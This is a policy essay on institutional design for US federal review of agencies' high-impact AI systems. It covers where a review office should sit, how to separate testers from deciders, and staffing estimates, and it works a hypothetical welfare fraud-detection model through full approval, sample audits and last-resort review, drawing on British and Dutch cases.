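*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the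 Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, describes a less formal arrangement. Two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. In a statement, it instead mentioned the President's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and continued American leadership.

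Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the President could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, it hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since.

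Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the center has stopped publishing its reports. Members of Congress were already asking why in August. The official reason for moving the leaders is plausible, since a test result is of little use if it reaches the people deciding on a model too late. But the center could send its results to the White House promptly without its staff taking direction from there. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one here because no document states who can instruct the staff or about what.

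### Where an AI reviewer could sit

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) compares a new agency, an office in an existing department, and a unit in the Executive Office of the President, such as OMB. It doesn't consider a body that serves Congress. It also came out three years before *Slaughter*, and its point that independent and executive agencies cannot give each other orders matters less now that Executive Order 14215 has put both under White House review.

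| Home | Authority | Independence | Technical recruitment | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Strong over agencies, weak over companies | Weak | Weak at present | The office is likely to last, but its standards may not |
| Commerce or a science agency | Weak over other departments | Weak without legal protection | Probably the best, with enough money | Good only with a statute |
| Independent commission | Whatever Congress grants | Moderate at best since *Slaughter* | Good, but slow to build | The agency would probably last, but its members might not |
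| Body serving Congress | Can investigate and publish, but not approve or stop | Strong against the President | Good, with enough money | Strong |

**OMB** has a great advantage because agencies already depend on it for their budgets and rules. The options memo also cites the neutrality of a White House unit, which does not run programs that compete with those of other departments. But OMB is not neutral on AI, because it has told agencies to adopt the technology faster. Bagley and Revesz compare their plan for central oversight to Justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for an elite group of nonpolitical officials within OMB who would make regulation more rational across agencies. Such a group could improve decisions, but it would still work for the President's budget director.

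A science agency can offer engineers laboratories, colleagues and technical work that OMB cannot easily match, but it has little power to make the Justice Department or Homeland Security change a system. According to the memo, an office inside an existing department may also have to adapt to its host's priorities. At the Commerce Department, those include helping American companies sell their products. As CAISSI's year shows, such an office can change quickly if its name, leader and reporting line all depend on the current administration.

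An independent commission would make the most sense for frontier models, because a regulator of private companies needs a statute anyway. Congress could give it clear powers, its own hiring rules and members from both parties. According to the memo, this option would probably cost the most to set up, and a new agency might draw work away from departments that understand their own fields. A central body that knew little about disability claims might also approve whatever the benefits agency recommended. After *Slaughter*, the same spending would buy less independence than it would have before.

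A body serving Congress, such as GAO or a new office modeled on it, is the hardest for a president to influence. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, the *Slaughter* majority accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions." But such a body could not approve or veto an agency's AI, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. Agencies could ignore its recommendations, as OMB did with most of GAO's recommendations about openness at OIRA. Congress can also put pressure on its own auditors by cutting their budget or choosing what they study.

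OMB is probably the best place to make the final decision on agencies' own AI, because no other candidate has comparable authority over every department, but it is a poor place to run the tests.

### Separating testers from deciders

Kagan's distinction between scientific findings and value judgments suggests how to divide the work. For the fraud-ranking software, testers in a science agency would measure how many fraudulent claims it finds and how many honest people it delays. An official in OMB would then decide whether finding 4,000 more fraudulent claims justifies almost doubling the delays for honest people with limited English. The official could reject the software or approve it with conditions, but could not change the test results. If the President disagreed, he could overrule the official and take responsibility for the decision, but the test results would stay the same.

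OIRA already oversees a similar division in federal statistics. OMB's 2024 Trust Regulation requires departments to let their statistical agencies make their own decisions about statistical work. It also calls for separate budget requests and consistent websites, and protects the confidentiality of people who supply data. A 2018 statute sets out the agencies' basic duties, including objectivity, so a president could not remove those duties by revoking the regulation. An AI testing center could have the same protections, plus a legal duty to publish its results on a fixed schedule. These protections would not prevent a president from replacing the center's director, but a new director who delayed or altered a report would be breaking a published rule.

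The office also has to choose how to employ its testers. Permanent government staff gain experience and have fewer conflicts of interest, but the options memo warns that they are expensive and may lose touch with industry. Visiting experts bring current knowledge but may return to a competitor of the company they tested. Outside specialists paid per review cost less, but many would have conflicts of interest or too little time. The memo's last option is a federally funded research and development center, a private organization that works mainly for the government over the long term. It would suit testing well because it can keep an experienced team together, as long as it does not also work for the companies whose products it tests. The government would still need a core of permanent officials who know enough to notice a bad test.

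Separating testers from deciders adds a step, and the memo warns that several layers of review can be slow and lead the last reviewer to approve whatever arrives. One deadline for both stages would limit the delay. Deciders can also influence results by choosing the questions. For example, an official could avoid having to explain error rates among people with limited English by never asking for them. The testers should therefore be free to run and publish tests that nobody requested, and any instruction to drop a test should be in writing.

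## A design for AI review, tested on one case

If an office in OMB made the final decisions on agencies' AI and a separate center ran the tests, the office would still have to decide how much of the work to leave to the agencies.

### Three ways to divide the work

The most demanding option is full approval, under which no agency may use a high-impact system until the office approves it. OIRA treats significant rules this way.

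With sample audits, agencies would approve their own systems, and the office would later test a random sample of them. An experiment with local governments in Brazil suggests that this can work if a bad result has consequences. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found in *Audit risk and rent extraction* that raising the yearly chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points. The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health care or on whether people receiving cash transfers were eligible. Zamboni and Litschig think officials may have expected weaker penalties in those areas.

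The office could instead leave ordinary cases to the agencies and take only waivers, disputes and the most serious uses. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness suggests a similar arrangement for OIRA, in which agencies would review their own rules first and OIRA would examine only selected ones. The center wants OIRA to spend the time saved on larger questions, including AI.

European data protection law already has a procedure of this kind. Under *Chapter IV Controller and processor* (2016), part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must consult the regulator before using personal data if its own assessment shows that the use would be high-risk without measures to reduce the risk. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to advise. Few organizations have used the procedure. When Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, surveyed regulators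 more than two years after the law took effect, Finland had received 90 requests, Sweden 30, the United Kingdom 10 and Germany one. Osiej and Czarnecki suggest that some organizations fear that consulting the regulator could lead to a fine, and that others assess their risks badly. A last-resort office that waited for agencies to refer their own problems would probably receive few cases too. It would need a fixed list of grave uses that it always reviews and a way for people outside government to bring disputes.

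### How many testers the office would need

According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies listed 94 more high-impact uses in 2025 than higher-risk uses in 2024, and about 9 percent of all listed systems are retired. If agencies replace that share of their high-impact uses each year and the total keeps growing by 94 a year, they will add about 130 new ones a year. This is only a rough estimate because the definition changed between the two inventories.

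Suppose also that:

- each of the 445 existing uses has one update a year that is large enough to need a repeat review
- a full review or an audit takes one tester six weeks, and a repeat review takes two
- a tester works 46 weeks a year
- sample audits cover 20 percent of high-impact uses each year
- the gravest uses are those in law enforcement, about 29 percent of the total, and the last-resort office also takes 30 waivers and disputes a year.

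| Division of work | Cases a year | Tester-weeks | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 130 full reviews and 445 repeat reviews | 1,670 | 36.3 |
| Sample audits | 89 audits | 534 | 11.6 |
| Last resort | 68 full reviews and 130 repeat reviews | 668 | 14.5 |

The table leaves out the first pass through existing systems, which temporary staff could do. Under full approval, updates take more review time than new systems. If each system needed two repeat reviews a year instead of one, the office would need 56 testers.

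A full-approval office with 30 testers could do 1,380 tester-weeks of work a year but would receive 1,670. The wait would therefore lengthen by about 11 weeks every year. Even if the office started with no backlog, it would begin to miss a 90-day deadline within eight months.

Forty testers would be enough at first. But if the number of high-impact uses kept rising by 94 a year, the extra updates would use up the spare capacity in about 11 months. The office would have to hire about four more testers every year to keep up. Real cases also arrive unevenly, so the office would need some spare capacity even with those hires.

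Sample audits cannot create a backlog that keeps growing, because the office decides how many to do, but they leave many systems unexamined. A system with a 20 percent chance of an audit each year has a 64 percent chance of running for two years without one.

### The fraud software under full approval

The hypothetical fraud-ranking software from earlier sections would find 4,000 more fraudulent claims a year than staff do. It would delay 2,800 more honest claimants with limited English, but 6,800 fewer other honest claimants.

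The agency submits the software on March 1. The vendor says the software cannot be biased against people with limited English because it has no data on language. This is a poor argument, because a model can be biased against a group even without data on who belongs to it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a child-welfare model in Latin America whose developers deliberately left out indigenous status. The model still gave indigenous children a higher predicted risk (1.0, against 0.78 for other children), and the missing data only made the gap harder to monitor.

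The office therefore needs the agency to record claimants' language for testing, even if the software never uses it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lacked this kind of data for the model it uses to detect fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department could test only one of nine legally protected characteristics, age, partly because too few of the claimants flagged as high-risk had answered its optional equality questions.

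Next, the testing center runs the software on past claims. Using only claims that staff had investigated would give misleading results, because staff did not choose those claims at random. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the cases used to train the model were labeled "investigation worthy," while staff normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

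DWP solves this well by sending staff a random control group of claims along with the ones its model flags, without telling them which are which. On that comparison, the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk. If the American agency used 2,000 of its 40,000 investigations to check randomly chosen claims, it would find at most about 600 fewer fraudulent claims a year and would learn what the software was missing.

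The office also has to choose a measure of fairness before it sees the results. Among people whose applications had no problem, Amsterdam's first model flagged 44 percent of those without Dutch nationality and 26 percent of Dutch people. But among the people it flagged, the Dutch were more likely to have done nothing wrong (40 percent against 33 percent). Each group could have cited one of these comparisons as evidence that the model was biased against it. When groups differ in how often their applications have real problems, a model generally can't be fair by both measures. The limit suggested earlier, that no group's honest claims face delays at more than twice the rate for everyone else, commits the office to the first measure in advance.

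In April, a legal aid organization reads the test results in the public record and objects that the software penalizes translated documents. British groups had to wait much longer for that kind of evidence. DWP began using its model in 2021 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The Public Law Project, a legal charity, needed a freedom of information request to get an internal analysis showing disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly, *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). After a parliamentary committee criticized its work on the subject, DWP promised to publish such analyses, according to Public Law Project.

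The office asks the vendor to rerun the test with better translations. The vendor is slow, and the 90-day deadline passes on May 30. Under the default proposed earlier, the software stays off, the office publishes a list of what is missing, and a named official has 30 days to decide. Compared with switching the software on in March, the agency misses about 1,300 more fraudulent claims over the four months, worth $2.7 million. Staff also delay about 2,300 other honest people whom the software would not have flagged.

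On June 29, the official approves the software for everyone except claimants with limited English. Staff will continue to choose those claimants' claims. The two groups' delay rates are then 1.6 and 1.2 percent, well within the limit.

Conditions like this can go unmet for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug early, on the condition that the company later confirms the benefit. By the end of 2021 it had done so for 278 applications, and 104 of these still had unfinished trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its planned completion date, according to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The condition on the fraud software is safer because the restriction stays in place until the agency produces evidence. If the vendor is late, the agency loses some of the software's benefit, but claimants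 with limited English face no extra risk.

In December, the vendor delivers a new version that treats both groups almost equally on past claims. Amsterdam had a similar result before its live trial, when it changed how much weight each past case had in training and nearly eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between people with Western and non-Western nationalities. When the city used the new model on real applications in 2023, the bias reversed. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations without being much better at finding problems, so the city abandoned it. The American office should therefore let the agency try the new version on limited-English claims in one region for three months, and lift the restriction elsewhere only if the live results are as good as the test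 results.

### The same software without prior approval

With sample audits, a senior official at the agency signs off on the software, which starts choosing from all claims on March 1. The legal aid organization can complain, but the agency decides whether the complaint is valid. No central deadline applies. If the agency approves the software on condition that the vendor fixes the language problem, the agency also decides whether the vendor has fixed it. In December the agency installs the new version after testing it on past claims, and may not notice if live results are worse.

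An audit could find the problem, but the agency must not control the report. The auditors of the Latin American child-welfare model reported in March 2020 that, among other things, it had rated as not at risk roughly one in four of the children whom authorities later separated from their families. The institutions that had commissioned the audit never published the report.

If the office is a last resort, the software also starts in March. Suppose the legal aid organization notices a pattern among its clients and files a dispute on September 1. The office again misses its 90-day deadline. Because the software is already in use, the default can no longer be to keep it off during the review. Instead, from November 30, the agency must let staff choose the limited-English claims until the office decides. The office then approves the software on the same condition as before. Because the agency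 wants that condition lifted, the office has to review the December version itself.

These are the results for the first year, compared with leaving the choice to staff and ignoring any effect of the new version:

| Division of work | Extra delays for honest claimants with limited English | Delays avoided for other honest claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | None | 4,500 |
| Sample audits, if none takes place that year | 2,800 | 6,800 |
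| Last resort | 2,100 | 6,800 |

Full approval leads to only slightly fewer delays than no review. The case for it depends on the view that an agency should not improve its service for most people by making one disadvantaged group wait much longer. If the software had not had this flaw, the four months would have left almost everyone worse off, which is a good reason not to require central approval for every high-impact system.

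A combination would probably work best. The office would approve the gravest uses in advance, hear disputes and waivers from all agencies, and audit 20 percent of the remaining systems each year. Under the assumptions above, this would take about 23 testers. The list of grave uses should include any system that helps decide benefits for more than a million people, so the office would review the fraud software before the agency used it. That would add few cases, since the Social Security Administration reports only nine high-impact uses.

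### Aims that conflict

A firm deadline prevents neglect but can produce careless decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA approvals pile up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then later have more safety problems. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, by Cohen, Gurun and Li, proposes that the regulator re-examine some drugs approved in busy periods before giving final permission. The AI office could do this with little extra work by repeating the tests on any system it approved in the last week before a deadline.

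But a thorough process can also make good evidence harder to gather. OMB's approval for a survey or form can take six to nine months, according to Brookings. The benefits agency might have to go through that process just to ask claimants what language they speak. OMB should give priority to requests for test data.

Openness is harder to reconcile with privacy and security, but outsiders don't always need to see the data. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them on real applicants' records and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A testing center separate from the agency could run such tests for researchers and advocacy groups, which would remove most of the need to trust the agency. The office could brief a congressional committee privately on more sensitive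 results. British legislators suggested something similar when they asked DWP to share its fairness results "in confidence if necessary," according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

Independence does not help much without the authority to demand evidence. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, looked into claims that DWP's model discriminated by nationality. It sought assurances from the department and closed the matter without further action in August 2026 (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The concerns may have been unfounded, but a watchdog that could run its own tests would be more convincing.

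Courts have independence and authority, but they usually act late and decide only the case before them. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the ruling as important but limited in its immediate effects, because it contains little about other fraud detection systems. So a court could be a useful backstop for the AI office, for instance by enforcing the office's duty to publish test results, but could not replace regular review.

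Central rules are most useful where agencies treat similar systems differently for no good reason. Brookings found that within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement labeled uses as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labeled its uses high-impact even when it noted that the output was not the sole basis. A central office could define "principal basis" for both agencies.

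The office would still need the agencies' help to interpret results. DWP points out that a group may appear to have a high fraud rate because fraudsters pretend to belong to it. An outside tester might not consider this possibility. The office should set the measures and the limits, and let the agency explain any unusual result in writing. It could also assign permanent teams to Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security, which account for 86 percent of high-impact uses. Those teams would learn how the departments work but might become too sympathetic to them, so the office should rotate some of the staff.

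### The case against any central office

A central office's mistake can affect every agency at once. Suppose ten agencies want the same flawed product, and any reviewer has a 10 percent chance of missing the flaw. If the agencies review it separately, one of them will miss the flaw on average, and the others can warn it. A single office will usually catch the flaw for everyone, but one time in ten it will let all ten agencies use the product. The average number of agencies affected is the same, but a single office makes it much more likely that all ten are affected.

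Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, raise related objections to a single international body for AI. Such a body may be slow to set up and adapt, lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and a public failure can discredit better plans. An ineffective body may also survive and block its replacement. All of these objections could apply to a national office.

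Political misuse may be the most serious danger. Government Executive reports that the administration ordered agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An office with a veto over high-impact systems could punish a company more quietly, by finding technical faults in its products and overlooking the same faults in a competitor's.

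The best reply is that leaving review to the agencies protects less than it seems to. Ten separate reviews help only if agencies carry them out, and agencies gave no information about independent review for 71 percent of their high-impact uses. Some may have done reviews without reporting them, but agencies described a review as established for only 37 of the 445 uses. The lack of a central office did not protect Anthropic either, because the President could give the order directly.

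A central office can also add to agencies' reviews without replacing them. If the agency and the office each have an independent 10 percent chance of missing a flaw, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. This benefit disappears if the agency stops looking because it expects the office to catch everything. The office should therefore return any submission that lacks serious tests, and GAO should retest some of the systems the office approves.

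Cihon and colleagues accept that brittleness depends more on design than on centralization, and suggest sunset clauses as one remedy. Congress could set the office to expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it. OMB's council of Chief AI Officers will end after five years unless the OMB director extends it.

These answers are good enough to justify an office that reviews grave uses and audits others. They are a weaker case for an office that must approve every use, because it would be slower and would have more chances to favor or punish companies. Requiring every refusal to cite a published test result, and applying the same test to competing products, would make misuse of the office easier to detect, but would not stop a president willing to misuse it openly.

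### How to tell within two years whether it works

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely measured how government AI performs once agencies use it. The office should therefore choose its measures before it opens and have GAO collect them.

The age of pending cases would show whether the office could handle its workload. If both the queue and the average wait were longer after 24 months than after 12, the office would need more testers or a shorter list of grave uses. GAO should also check whether systems approved just before a deadline failed later tests more often than others.

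The office could test whether prior review prevents mistakes by running an experiment on systems outside the list of grave uses. Sample audits would cover about 126 of these in two years. The office could review a random half of them before use, and auditors could then compare the two halves without knowing which was which. Suppose 20 percent of the systems approved only by agencies had a serious fault, compared with 5 percent of those the office had also reviewed. The auditors would find about 13 faulty systems in one half and three in the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A smaller effect, such as 15 percent against 10 percent, would take more than two years to detect.

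The office should also count overdue conditions. It should aim to do much better than the FDA, since most software tests take weeks rather than years. Two random checks of agencies' labels, a year apart, would show whether agencies were classifying their systems more accurately. The checks should include systems missing from agencies' inventories, since GAO has already had to tell 15 agencies to correct theirs.

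For the people affected, the most useful figures are wrongful delays in each group and the number of decisions reversed on appeal. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025, so that number should rise quickly. Surveys could also help if they asked benefit recipients themselves. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, and that even a right of appeal raises recipients' trust only slightly. Low trust would therefore not prove that the office had failed.

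If the systems the office reviewed in advance turn out to have as many serious faults as other systems, Congress should not require prior approval for more systems. The office could assign those testers to audits instead.
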